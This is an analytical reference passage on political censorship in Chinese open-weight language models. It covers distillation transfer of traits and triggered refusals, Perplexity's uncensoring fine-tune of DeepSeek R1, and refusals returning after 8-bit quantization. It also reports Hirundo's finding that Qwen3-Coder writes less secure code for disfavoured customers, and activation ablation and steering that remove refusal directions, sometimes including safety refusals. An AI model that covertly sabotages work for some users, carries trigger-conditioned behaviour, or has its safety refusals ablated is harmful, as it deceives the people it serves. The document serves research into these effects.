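Subliminal learning occurs only under narrow conditions, the most important being that teacher and student come from the same starting model. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that the effect does not appear when the starting models differ. DeepSeek's students don't meet this condition, because R1 was built on DeepSeek's own V3 base model and the students were built on Qwen and Llama.

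Nief and colleagues also found that the effect occurred only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed, and not when they trained all the weights. It was strongest for medium-sized add-ons and never appeared in Llama 3.1. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. One Qwen student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

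A newer result weakens the condition about starting models. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the other to accept harm to people in pursuit of a business goal. They had both versions answer the same science and mathematics questions, then trained students from several model families on only the correct answers. In test scenarios, a Qwen2.5-7B student of the harm-avoiding teacher avoided harm 58.7% of the time, compared with 31.0% for a student of the harm-accepting one. The gap was nearly as wide, at 23.5 percentage points, for students built on IBM's Granite model. With a teacher from the French company Mistral, the effect was weaker and less consistent.

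Tang and Yen found no consistent effect on how often students refused harmful requests. But the two teachers hardly differed in their own refusals, so the result doesn't show that refusals fail to transfer.

The closest parallel to political avoidance is an experiment by Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They trained teachers to refuse when a prompt contained a trigger and to behave normally otherwise, much as R1 avoids Chinese politics but answers most other questions. With the most effective trigger, a combination of common words, the teachers refused 99% to 100% of the time. They then trained students on ordinary text or number sequences from these teachers, with no examples of triggered refusals. The students refused at most 3% of triggered prompts, even when teacher and student had started from the same model.

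The refusals did pass to students that learned to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token, rather than just its finished text. After training this way on ordinary requests, the students refused between 19% and 85.5% of triggered prompts. To explain the contrast, Mansurov and colleagues argue that a broad trait slightly alters the teacher's choices in all kinds of text, whereas a conditional refusal leaves the text unchanged wherever the trigger is absent. Their models were small, with four billion parameters or fewer, and a few trigger words are a cruder condition than a political subject.

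DeepSeek trained its students on finished text, so they are unlikely to have learned R1's refusals from algebra problems. The refusals would have had to be among the general examples. The students could have learned to give official-line answers from a wider range of examples, though nobody has tested this. A favourable attitude to the government might affect many answers that are not openly political, much as the attitude to harm did in Tang and Yen's experiment.

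Distillation is a poor measure of how hard it is to train a behaviour out of the teacher. A developer could give a model avoidance that no retraining would remove, and its students would still lack it if the transferred text contained only mathematics. R1's avoidance usually disappears as soon as it starts reasoning, yet ten copies of its answers were enough to make another model censor most questions about Taiwan. A student's behaviour mainly shows whether the avoidance appeared in its training examples. Researchers have to retrain R1 itself to find out how hard its avoidance is to remove.

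## Retraining a model to answer: R1 1776 and later versions

Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, retrained R1 within weeks of its release. According to Artificial Analysis' *R1 1776*, Perplexity released the retrained model, R1 1776, on 18 February 2025. It has 671 billion parameters, the same number as R1, and anyone can download it. Perplexity used an uncensoring fine-tune, which is further training meant to make a model answer questions that its original developer had trained it to avoid.

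Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* reproduces the company's description of the method. Human experts listed about 300 topics that the Chinese government is known to censor. Perplexity used the list to build a multilingual classifier, a program that detects whether a prompt touches on one of those topics. It then collected user questions that the classifier flagged with high confidence, keeping only those from users who had agreed to such use and dropping any that contained personal information. That left 40,000 prompts, or roughly 130 per topic.

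Each prompt also needed a good answer with a reasoning trace, which R1 could not be relied on to supply because it would have given the official line. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that Perplexity found getting these answers one of the biggest challenges and has not disclosed where they came from. Any errors in them could have passed into the model.

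The download page for Perplexity's R1 1776 describes two tests of the model. The first used more than 1,000 examples on sensitive subjects in several languages. Human annotators and language models judged how likely R1 1776 was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. In the second, R1 1776 performed on par with R1 on standard benchmarks of mathematics and reasoning. Neither test measured whether the new answers about China were true.

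Naseh and colleagues independently tested R1 1776 through Perplexity's API, using the 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored. R1 1776 censored none of them, whereas R1 had still censored 215 when the start of its reasoning was supplied. R1's avoidance was therefore shallow in the sense that targeted training removed it. Perplexity found no resulting decline in mathematics or reasoning.

We can infer little about how shallow the censorship was from the use of 40,000 prompts to remove it. R1 1776 is one model trained on one set of examples, so we cannot tell whether 400 prompts would have worked as well. They might have, given that ten examples were enough to make a Qwen model censor most questions about Taiwan. The outside test also does not show how far the retraining reaches beyond the topics on Perplexity's list, since the subjects of the test's 10,030 prompts must overlap heavily with that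 list.

### More willing, less accurate

Naseh and colleagues compared the accuracy of R1 1776 with that of the original R1, whose reasoning they had started themselves. They sampled 600 of the prompts, 200 each from Reddit, Twitter and the questions GPT-4o had written. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, each read both answers to each prompt and chose the more accurate one.

| Judge | Preferred R1 | Preferred R1 1776 |
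|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.2% | 41.8% |
| o3 | 62.5% | 37.5% |

With 600 prompts, chance would produce a split as uneven as GPT-4.1's far less than once in a thousand tries. But the judges had to pick a winner each time, so the percentages don't show how many errors either model made. R1 could have won most of its comparisons by getting just one more date right. Both judges also come from the same company and may share mistakes about Chinese history.

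One of the errors was substantial. Asked about the dissident Qin Yongmin, R1 1776 described him as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a 2008 manifesto for constitutional democracy. GPT-4.1 identified both claims as false. Qin's activism began with the Democracy Wall movement of the late 1970s, and he signed Charter 08 but did not help write it. R1's answer had these facts right.

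The mistake suggests why a model can become more willing to answer without becoming more accurate. Tiananmen and Charter 08 are probably the two most famous episodes in modern Chinese dissent, and R1 1776 attached both to a less famous dissident. Thousands of frank, detailed examples teach a model what an answer about a dissident looks like, but they cannot cover every dissident's biography. When the model is unsure about someone's life, it can still produce the expected kind of answer by filling it with typical events. Alternatively, some of Perplexity's undisclosed training answers may have been wrong. Naseh and colleagues tested neither explanation.

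The retraining may also have changed the slant of the answers. When GPT-4.1 compared answers from R1 and R1 1776 with those from OpenAI's o3-mini-high, it judged R1's closer in 69.8% of cases. Naseh and colleagues treat o3-mini-high as relatively unbiased on China and suggest that R1 1776 may still be biased. This is weaker evidence than the accuracy result, because an answer can differ from the reference in length or tone alone. Still, R1 1776's account of Qin reads like a tribute, and a test that penalises only evasion and sanitised answers would miss bias in that direction.

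### The refusals that returned in 8 bits

Perplexity also made a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 from DeepSeek's 70B student, the Llama model that had picked up political refusals through distillation. Perplexity was therefore the third company to train this model, after Meta and DeepSeek.

Rager and colleagues tested two copies of the 70B version, one storing each weight in 16 bits and the other in 8. Storing weights in fewer bits, called quantization, rounds their values. In this case it halves the memory needed, from about 140 gigabytes to 70. Companies routinely quantize models to run them more cheaply.

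The researchers ran the same search for refused subjects that they had run on DeepSeek's student model. The 8-bit copy refused 10 clusters of politically sensitive topics, including Taiwan and Xinjiang, the Covid-19 pandemic, and censorship, while the 16-bit copy refused none of them. The difference appeared in both English and Chinese.

When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 8-bit copy reverted to R1's way of refusing, with an empty reasoning trace and R1's stock apology. The 16-bit copy reasoned about the question and described the protests.

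Rager and colleagues saw similar censorship through Perplexity's official API, so the company's customers were affected too. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the API was serving a quantized version of the model, whereas the company had evaluated the unquantized version during development. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025, seven weeks after the release. Naseh and colleagues found no censorship through the same API, but they probably collected their answers after the fix, because the models they used as judges, GPT-4.1 and o3, were not released until mid-April.

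### What rounding does to a fine-tune

A worked example shows how rounding might interfere with retraining. Its numbers are illustrative because Rager and colleagues did not report how far Perplexity's training moved the weights.

A common 8-bit scheme stores each weight as a whole number between −127 and 127, which the software multiplies by a fixed step. If the largest weight in a group is about 0.1, the step is 0.1 divided by 127, or roughly 0.0008. Every weight in the group then has to take the nearest multiple of 0.0008. Suppose that fine-tuning had raised two weights by 0.0003 each:

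| | Before fine-tuning | Stored in 8 bits as | After fine-tuning | Stored in 8 bits as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight A | 0.0095 | 0.0096 | 0.0098 | 0.0096 |
| Weight B | 0.0099 | 0.0096 | 0.0102 | 0.0104 |

Rounding erases the change to weight A and turns the change to weight B into a full step of 0.0008. A weight's rounded value changes only if the shift moves the weight past the midpoint between two multiples. If the original weights are spread evenly between multiples, about 38% change (0.0003 divided by 0.0008). The other 62% round to the same value as they would have without fine-tuning. The common 16-bit format has much finer steps, about 0.00006 for weights near 0.01, so a shift of 0.0003 spans about five steps and survives almost intact.

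Storing the weights in 8 bits preserves the average change from fine-tuning, even though 62% of the weights don't move. The other 38% move by 0.0008, which is more than the fine-tuning changed them, so the average change is still 0.38 times 0.0008, or 0.0003. Rounding does make the change uneven from weight to weight, but each number a model computes is a sum of contributions from thousands of weights, so most of the unevenness cancels. Rounding would do more damage to a fine-tune that depended on precise differences between weights.

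Rounding could therefore weaken or blur a fine-tune, but this arithmetic alone doesn't predict that R1's refusals would return on topic after topic. Something would have to amplify a small disturbance. The empty trace could plausibly do this, because whether these models reason depends on a single token. If Perplexity's training had left reasoning only slightly more likely than closing the trace, rounding could make closing it more likely, and the stock refusal would follow.

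The 8-bit copy returned to DeepSeek's behaviour rather than Llama's. If rounding had undone all the later training equally, the model would have moved back towards Llama-3.3-70B and answered the questions. Instead, it lost the effects of Perplexity's training but kept those of DeepSeek's. This may mean that the avoidance was more firmly fixed than its removal, perhaps because DeepSeek had trained on about 800,000 examples and moved the weights further.

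This explanation is conjecture. Rager and colleagues showed that the two copies behaved differently, but did not establish the mechanism. A difference in the software around the copies, such as the chat template, could also have contributed. Researchers could test the explanation directly by using the same template for both copies and comparing how strongly each favours closing the trace.

Whatever the mechanism, changing the storage format was enough to bring back R1's behaviour, even though Perplexity's benchmark had found no censorship in the 16-bit model. Testing the 16-bit model's answers alone could not have shown that the behaviour was so easy to restore.

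### Altered Qwen models in late 2026

In October and November 2026, three companies published altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen models with their own measurements. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an article by a community that covers online censorship, describes the work of two of the companies, Interpretic AI and Hirundo.

Interpretic altered Qwen3.8-27B and released the new version on 31 October. It tested both versions in Chinese on Pan and Xu's 145 questions, and another language model judged the answers. Of the 113 politically sensitive questions, the original censored 98 and the altered version 4. Pan and Xu chose the questions before this model existed, so the selection can't explain the drop. Interpretic calls the change a "targeted weight edit" on its model page but offers no paper or code, so it may not have involved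 retraining. Interpretic also doesn't name the judge, and it cautions that a substantive answer may still be incorrect.

Hirundo altered Qwen3-Coder, a model for writing software, using what it calls behavioural unlearning, extra training meant to remove one behaviour and leave other abilities alone. On Hirundo's own 500-question benchmark, the share of answers containing censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 46.6% to 4.0%. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026), Hirundo's own account of the work, reports that the share for the general-purpose Qwen3.6-35B-A3B fell from 89.8% to 2.8% on the same benchmark.

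Both companies publish the altered models they measure, and Hirundo also repairs models for organisations that run them. According to the article on the two releases, no outside replication had been found by 1 November. The reductions are plausible given what Naseh and colleagues found with R1 1776, but they lack an independent check like the one R1 1776 received.

The third release measures facts separately from political framing. Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes a retrained version of the same Qwen3.8-27B that Interpretic altered. Nous Research trained it on answers from Inkling, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab. According to *Arete-27B* (2026), an article on a Korean forum for machine-learning developers, the training made two passes over about 26 million tokens and used no reinforcement learning.

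Nous Research wrote 803 test prompts in English and took two to four required facts for each from a published source. A language model then gave each answer two scores. The fact score runs from 0 to 5 and rises with the share of required facts that the answer states, but an answer that denies even one of them scores 0. The propaganda score records whether the answer adopts the Chinese state's account as its own, and the scoring model must quote the phrase that does so.

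| Model | Fact score | Answers adopting the official account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.32 | 22% |
| Arete-27B | 2.98 | 0.9% |
| Inkling (the teacher) | 3.96 | 0.3% |
| GLM 5.3 | 3.10 | 15% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.58 | 0.5% |

The retraining removed nearly all the official-line answers and raised the fact score by less than a point. Even that gain may have occurred without the model learning anything. If every official-line answer from the original model had scored 0, the remaining 78% would have averaged 2.97 (2.32 divided by 0.78), almost exactly the retrained model's overall score. The assumption is extreme, since some official-line answers did state the facts, but it shows that the scoring rule alone could account for most of the improvement. A fall in refusals would have a similar effect.

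The other rows also show that a model can adopt the official account more often than another and still score higher on facts. GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, adopted it in 15% of its answers and still had a slightly higher fact score than Arete-27B. Google's Gemma almost never adopted it and had a lower fact score.

On the same original model, Interpretic found that 86.7% of answers were censored, while Nous Research found that 22% adopted the official account. These figures measure different things. Interpretic asked sensitive questions in Chinese and counted censorship in general. Nous Research asked in English, included subjects such as education and the environment, and did not count a bare refusal as propaganda. Nous Research's stated aim was to reinforce Western values, and its propaganda score records only the Chinese state's framing, so it would not detect a bias in the other direction.

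### Political training and insecure code

Hirundo also claims that Qwen3-Coder's political training makes it write less secure software for customers whom Beijing opposes, and that removing the training fixes this. If this is right, the model's political behaviour is linked to an ability that seems unrelated to politics.

Hirundo had the model repeatedly build the same web service, with user accounts and storage for private text, changing only the phrase that identified the customer. The model built 190 apps each for a US defence contractor, a Chinese defence contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group, and 380 for neutral customers. Hirundo then attacked each app with ready-made exploits.

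At least one attack succeeded against 70% of the apps for the US contractor and 59% of those for the Chinese contractor. Apps for the Hong Kong group were 28% more likely than the neutral ones to let any logged-in user read everyone's private data. In a smaller set of runs where the prompt also asked for secure code, attacks succeeded against 74% of the apps for the US contractor and 59% of the neutral ones. None of these three gaps was statistically significant in the altered model.

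Luria presents this as proof that the vulnerability is in the weights. That much follows, since Hirundo ran the model itself and no outside server could have interfered. The result also fits earlier findings by the security companies CrowdStrike and Booz Allen, which reported that Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when a prompt mentioned a subject or customer that Beijing opposes.

Showing that the political training causes the gaps is harder. Unlearning changes many weights, and it could have disturbed the model's response to customers' names for some other reason. The case would be much stronger if a control model had kept the gaps after the same amount of unlearning aimed at something unrelated to politics.

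The sample sizes also limit what the disappearance of the gaps can show. With 190 apps per customer, a difference has to be about 10 percentage points to be significant at the usual threshold. The original gap between the two contractors was 11 points, so it could have shrunk by only half and still lost significance. One difference in Hirundo's appendix did remain significant, with the altered model still writing less secure code for the US contractor than for the neutral customers. Hirundo suggests that the model was now responding to the type of organisation instead of the country.

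The experiment covered one model and one programming task, which Hirundo chose from 11 because it had shown the clearest gap in a small trial. The company says it can't tell whether anyone created the gap on purpose. Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, adds that the code was poor for everyone. Even the best-treated customer's apps failed 59% of the time, so anyone using the model needs other checks anyway.

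Hirundo's removal is less complete when a model judges requests instead of answering them. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) reports Hirundo's tests of small "decision models", which determine what a larger AI system may answer, search for or do. Many companies build these on Qwen. On a 100-point scale of how much a request deserved restriction, Perplexity's model rated requests about China 16 points higher than comparable requests about other places. OpenAI's equivalent showed almost no difference.

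Hirundo patched 17 such models and tested them on 496 matched pairs of requests. The bias fell by 46% to 82%, depending on the model, whereas the company had reported cuts of more than 90% in censored answers. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the smaller reductions suggest that some of the political training can still affect a model's judgements after most of its effect on the model's answers has been removed.

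## Removing the political direction from a model's activations

Retraining changes billions of weights at once, so it can remove a behaviour without revealing which part of the model's computation produced it. Researchers can look for that part by leaving the weights alone and changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads a question. Removing one narrow component of the activations may end the avoidance and leave the facts intact, or it may disrupt both.

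### Directions and ablation

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the list contains 4,096 numbers, which one can treat as the coordinates of a point in 4,096-dimensional space.

A researcher finds a direction in a model's activations by running two sets of prompts through the model, averaging the activations for each set and subtracting one average from the other. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) applied this method to harmful requests, which chat models normally refuse, and harmless ones. The resulting difference is the refusal direction. Removing it at every layer largely disabled refusals on 100 harmful instructions, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. A political direction is the same kind of difference, estimated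 from politically sensitive questions and matched neutral ones.

Ablation means removing a direction from the activations. If h is an activation and v is the direction scaled to length 1, the new activation is:

h′ = h − α(h · v)v

The product h · v measures how far h extends along v, and α sets the strength of the ablation. With α = 1, ablation removes exactly the component of h along v and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged.

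Suppose activations had only two numbers, and averaged (5, 4) on political questions and (2, 0) on neutral ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives v = (0.6, 0.8). For a political question with h = (6, 3), the component along v is 6 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 6. Subtracting 6v, which is (3.6, 4.8), leaves (2.4, −1.8). The component along v is now 2.4 × 0.6 − 1.8 × 0.8 = 0.

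With α = 2, the component changes from 6 to −6 instead of disappearing. With α = 8, it becomes −42, while the neutral questions in this example average 1.2. A strong "ablation" can therefore push a model into a state that no ordinary question would produce.

### Why perfect detection proves little

Many studies first check whether a model's activations distinguish political questions from others. They usually do this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that separates two sets of activations with a flat boundary. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, trained probes on 24 politically sensitive prompts and 24 neutral ones in nine open-weight models. The probes were 100% accurate in every model at every layer tested.

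Probes that distinguished food from technology were just as accurate. From the third layer of Qwen3-8B onwards, so were probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. This is because the activations have so many dimensions. On a flat sheet, a straight line can split three points into any two groups, as long as the points don't lie in a row. It can't always split four points. If they form a square and the diagonal corners belong together, no line separates the pairs. Each extra dimension allows one more point, so in 4,096 dimensions a flat boundary can generally split up to 4,097 points in any way. A probe would therefore almost certainly separate 48 prompts, however they were labelled.

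Testing a probe on a topic it wasn't trained on is better, because memorising the training prompts doesn't help there. Frank's prompts covered six topics: Tiananmen, Tibet, Xinjiang, Hong Kong, Covid-19, and Xi Jinping and the Communist Party. Frank trained each probe on five and tested it on the sixth. In a similar test on unseen prompts, the probes with shuffled labels were right only about half the time. With the true labels, average accuracy on the held-out topic ranged from 93.8% to 100% across eight models, at each model's best layer, which Frank picked after seeing the results. For GLM-4-9B, from the Chinese company Zhipu, the best layer reached 94.8%, but the average over a band of middle and later layers was 78.8%.

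It is less clear what the probes detected, because the neutral prompts covered comparable subjects unconnected with the Chinese government. A probe could therefore succeed on a new topic just by recognising that the question was about China. Probes scored 99% on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, although Microsoft is under no Chinese mandate. They also detected political content in the activations of Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, but that model refused none of the political questions in English, so detection doesn't determine the response. Frank calls the step from detection to response "routing", and tested it by ablation.

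### Ablation in four models

Frank ablated the political direction in Qwen3-8B, GLM-4-9B, Phi-4-mini and the 7B Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The paper's main result is that ablation removed censorship and produced accurate answers in every model except Qwen3-8B.

The paper's own tables support this only weakly. Human raters sorted 96 answers from a panel of models, with Qwen3-8B's results reported separately. One third came from unaltered models, one third followed ablation of the political direction, and one third followed ablation of a safety direction built from harmful and harmless requests. Converted from percentages, the counts out of 32 are:

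| Condition | Accurate | Partly factual | Evasive | Confabulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 15 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Political direction ablated | 17 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Safety direction ablated | 14 | 11 | 5 | 2 |

Accurate answers rose from 46.9% to 53.1%, a difference of two answers that could easily be due to chance. The total including partly factual answers rose from 20 to 24 with the political direction ablated, and to 25 with the safety direction ablated. The panel is therefore no evidence that the political direction mattered more than the safety one. It also pools the models, so it doesn't show how accurate each one was.

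Before ablation, GLM-4-9B refused five of 48 prompts, Phi-4-mini three and the DeepSeek student two, so there were few refusals to remove. The prompts were in English, and all three models refuse more often in Chinese. Frank reports that ablating the political direction eliminated every refusal. But ablating a control direction unrelated to politics, estimated from differences in sentiment, changed Phi-4-mini's count by four, a larger change than eliminating its three original refusals.

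Qwen3-8B is the more informative case, because it refused 17 of 72 prompts (23.6%) and removing a control direction never changed that count by more than two. Removing a political direction drawn from eight topics cut the refusal rate only to about 18%, or roughly 13 prompts. Removing a direction built on Tiananmen alone cut refusals of Tiananmen questions from about 100% to zero.

Frank had chosen the strength of that intervention partly by using the same prompts that measured its effect, and therefore repeated the test with separate prompts. The unaltered model refused none of the ten evaluation questions in the repeat test, so the test could not show that ablation removes refusals. When the ablation was applied at two of the six layers tested, the model refused one question that it had answered when unaltered.

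A follow-up study suggests why the Tiananmen direction worked so much better. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, asked Qwen3-8B 120 questions on 15 political topics. The model refused all eight about Tiananmen and only one of the other 112. A direction averaged over many topics therefore mostly reflects questions the model answers, and it may describe their subject matter much better than it describes refusal. In the same study, subtracting a political direction more and more strongly reduced Tiananmen refusals from 100% to zero.

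### Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen

Ablating the political direction stopped Qwen3-8B from refusing, but only one of its 96 responses was accurate. Some substituted Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen, or Waterloo for the Hundred Flowers campaign, in which Mao Zedong invited criticism of the party in 1956 and then punished the critics.

Frank puts the rate of such confabulation at 72% and describes it as wrong events or wrong dates, but those account for only 59% of responses (39% wrong events and 20% wrong dates). Allowing for rounding, the 72% must also include the 14% that were generic filler. Another 19% of responses were garbled.

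Frank's explanation is that this model's political direction is entangled with factual knowledge. Whatever marks a question about Tiananmen as sensitive also helps to identify the event as Chinese and as having happened in 1989, so removing the direction removes that information too. The choice of neutral prompts may have contributed. If they concerned other countries, the difference between the averages would contain "about China" as well as "sensitive", and a model that had lost "about China" might well produce a famous event from elsewhere. The prompts can't be the whole explanation, because Frank used the same ones to build the directions for the other models, and those models produced no wrong events.

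The model may also confuse events because the intervention is too strong. Frank used strengths (α) between 2 and 20, all of which reverse the component along the political direction instead of removing it. Ablating the safety direction in Qwen3-8B produced no wrong events, which seems to count against this explanation. But the amount subtracted is α(h · v), which depends on the size of the activation's component along the direction. A question about Tiananmen probably has a much larger component along the political direction than along the safety one, so the same α would displace its activation much more. Repeating the experiment with α = 1 would show whether the model still confuses events after an exact projection.

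Removing the safety direction from Qwen3-8B's activations didn't produce any fully accurate answers either. Of the 48 responses, 35% were still refusals and 23% were evasive.

### What right angles between directions show

If political avoidance and safety refusals depended on the same direction, removing that direction would remove both. Casademunt and colleagues tried removing a refusal direction, built from harmful and harmless prompts, from Chinese models. Refusals of political questions resemble refusals of harmful ones, so they reasoned that this might make a model treat every political question as harmless.

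Frank looked for overlap by measuring the cosine of the angle between each model's political and safety directions. A cosine of 1 means the directions coincide, and 0 means they are at right angles. With a safety direction estimated from 120 pairs of prompts, the cosine was between −0.14 and 0.07 in four of five models. For Yi-1.5-9B, an earlier estimate from only eight pairs had given 0.83, but the larger set gave about 0.06.

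GLM-4-9B seemed to be the exception, with a cosine of 0.93 in its early layers. When Frank used a broader set of political prompts, the cosine fell to 0.16, with a margin of error that included zero. The apparent coupling depended on which prompts Frank used to define "political".

Near-right angles are weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than they may appear. In 4,096 dimensions, two directions chosen at random are almost always nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. Directions that point different ways can also control the same behaviour. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, estimated directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete requests and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, typical cosines between them were 0.4 to 0.6, and some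 pairs were nearly at right angles. Yet adding almost any of the 11 made the three models tested refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests.

Removing directions had less uniform effects. In Joad and colleagues' tests, removing most of the directions drawn from a single kind of refusal undid fewer than a quarter of the refusals, while removing a direction drawn from all 11 kinds undid between 70% and 87%. This seems to conflict with Frank's result for Qwen3-8B, where the direction drawn from many topics had the weaker effect. The results probably differ because Joad and colleagues averaged over prompts the model was meant to refuse, whereas Frank averaged over prompts on sensitive subjects whether or not the model refused them.

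Frank also copied Qwen3-8B's political direction into GLM-4-9B. The copied direction was almost at right angles to GLM's own, with a cosine of 0.004, and GLM still refused four of 48 prompts, compared with five before. Frank concludes that political directions are specific to each model. But a copied direction would probably fail even if both models worked in the same way, because separately trained models have no common coordinates. The 500th number in one model's activation has no particular relation to the 500th in another's.

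A fairer comparison first translates directions from one model to the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, did this for Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by training a crosscoder, which learns a dictionary of directions from both models' activations on the same text. Only some of these directions exist in both models. A flattery direction they had found in Llama produced similar flattery in Qwen after translation, so directions can transfer between models.

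Jiralerspong and Bricken found a direction only in Qwen that they call "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. They tested it by steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations. The unaltered Qwen refused to answer when asked about Tiananmen. Steering one way made it write propaganda, and steering the other way made its answer more truthful. Across 30 prompts, steering had a strong effect in Qwen and almost none in Llama. They also found a similar direction in a later R1 student built on Qwen3-8B.

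This is better evidence than Frank's failed copy that the two models represent the official position differently, although Llama may still represent the concept in some other way. It also suggests that refusals and official-line answers are related inside Qwen, since changing the strength of a single direction can move the model between them. Jiralerspong and Bricken also found narrower directions, including ones for the status of Taiwan and Hong Kong, but these appeared in only two of three training runs, while the broad direction appeared in all three.

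### Many components, one direction

A direction describes a change in the activations but doesn't identify the components that cause it. In a follow-up, Frank looked for these components among Qwen3-8B's 1,152 attention heads, which carry information between tokens.

Frank ran matched sensitive and neutral prompts, swapped the activations of individual attention heads between them, and measured how readily the model would continue with the answer it had given to the neutral prompt. Of the ten heads Frank tested this way, one in layer 17 had the clearest effect. Giving it the neutral prompt's activation closed 1.1% of the gap in this measure between sensitive and neutral prompts. When Frank disabled the head, five of six later heads contributed less to refusal. Frank therefore calls it a gate and the later heads amplifiers.

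The 1.1% effect is small, but none of 10,000 random comparisons matched the head's combined score. Frank found the same arrangement in Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, and measured its effect on responses to harmful requests. In Phi-4-mini, human raters counted 33 refusals in 33 responses from the unaltered model, and 32 after Frank intervened on the gate alone. Intervening on ten heads across several layers reduced the count to 8. In Gemma-2-2B, the model still refused 29 of 30 requests after an intervention on groups of heads. Frank did not run an equivalent test of heads on political answers, so the evidence for Qwen3-8B's political circuit comes from measurements inside the model rather than from its answers.

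A behaviour can depend on many attention heads and still be removable through one direction. Each head adds its output to the same running activation. If ten heads all add to one direction, removing that direction cancels the effect of all ten. Easy removal therefore doesn't mean that training changed only a small part of the model.

### Steering refusals and reasoning separately

Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 avoid many political questions by leaving the reasoning trace empty, whether or not they also refuse. In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans estimated separate directions for refusal and for this thought suppression.

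For the refusal vector, the researchers weighted each prompt's activation by how likely the model was to refuse the prompt. For the thought-suppression vector, they computed a precise score for each prompt from the first token after the marker that opens the reasoning trace. The score is the probability that this token ends the reasoning minus the probability that it begins it. The thought-suppression vector tracked this score more closely than the refusal vector tracked refusals, perhaps because refusals are harder to measure.

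The intervention removes an activation's component along the vector, measured from a neutral reference point, then adds a chosen amount back along it. This amount is usually between −1, which steers the model toward answering, and 1, which steers it toward refusing. At zero, ordinary chat models still refused harmful requests about half the time, so removing the refusal signal alone did not make them reliably comply. Steering to −1 lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average probability of refusal on 100 harmful requests from 0.91 to 0.06.

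Steering the 7B model distilled from R1 away from thought suppression made it more likely to reason. Cyberey and Evans give examples of the effect on political answers but don't report how often the model stopped avoiding questions. In one example, the steered model explained why Tiananmen is a taboo subject, including the government's censorship of it. In another, the unsteered model asserted Beijing's position on Taiwan. At a steering strength of −0.5, it acknowledged that the matter was complex, and at −1.5 it recognised Taiwan as an independent nation.

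The Tiananmen example shows that the student could state information it had withheld. The Taiwan example is harder to interpret, because the answer kept changing as the researchers increased the steering strength. There is no more reason to think that a setting of −1.5 reveals the model's own position than to think that zero does.

### Political refusals removed, safety refusals kept

In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) achieved the largest measured reduction in political avoidance. They had another language model judge the target model's responses, then contrasted the prompts the target avoided with those it answered, rather than contrasting sensitive subjects with neutral ones. The judge counted official-line answers, deflection and feigned ignorance as refusals, so their "refusal rate" covers most of what this reference calls mandated avoidance.

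They tested three Qwen3 models on 340 prompts about Chinese politics and 100 harmful requests that a model should refuse:

| Model | Political refusals before | After | Safety refusals before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80B, reasoning | 92.35% | 23.82% | 99% | 99% |
| 4B, reasoning | 81.47% | 34.71% | 98% | 78% |
| 4B, no reasoning | 89.12% | 32.65% | 99% | 55% |

García-Ferrero and colleagues consider a political refusal rate of 30% to 40% a reasonable target, because some prompts incite insurrection. By that standard, steering removed the unwanted avoidance from all three models, but it left safety refusals intact only in the largest, an 80B model. The researchers suggest that a large model represents different kinds of refusal separately, while a small one merges them. That is plausible, but the 80B model also has a different architecture from the others, and three models are too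 few to isolate the effect of size.

The result for the 80B model also depended on how the researchers estimated the direction. They tried four formulas on each of two sets of prompts. The best combination used the more varied set and a formula that gives less weight to dimensions along which ordinary prompts vary a lot. The other seven combinations left safety refusals between 81% and 92%. One of these, the simple difference of averages between avoided political prompts and ordinary questions about China, cut political refusals to 33.24% but also cut safety refusals to 81%.

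That combination lowered the model's score on a set of difficult engineering questions from 76.88% to 67.70%, but its scores in school mathematics and in following instructions hardly changed.

García-Ferrero and colleagues did not measure whether the new answers were true. They print the steered 80B model's answer about Tiananmen, a long and mostly recognisable account of the protests and killings that the unaltered model had refused to give. The answer also names Chen Ziming as a student leader among the victims, but Chen was imprisoned after the crackdown and died in 2014. Steering therefore brought out facts the model had learned, but also at least one false claim.

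They also argue that refusal can't lie in a single direction, because the ten largest numbers in their vector make up only 1.9% of its total magnitude. But they confuse a direction with a coordinate. The vector (0.6, 0.8) in the earlier example is a single direction even though it uses both of its coordinates.

### What "one direction suffices" would show

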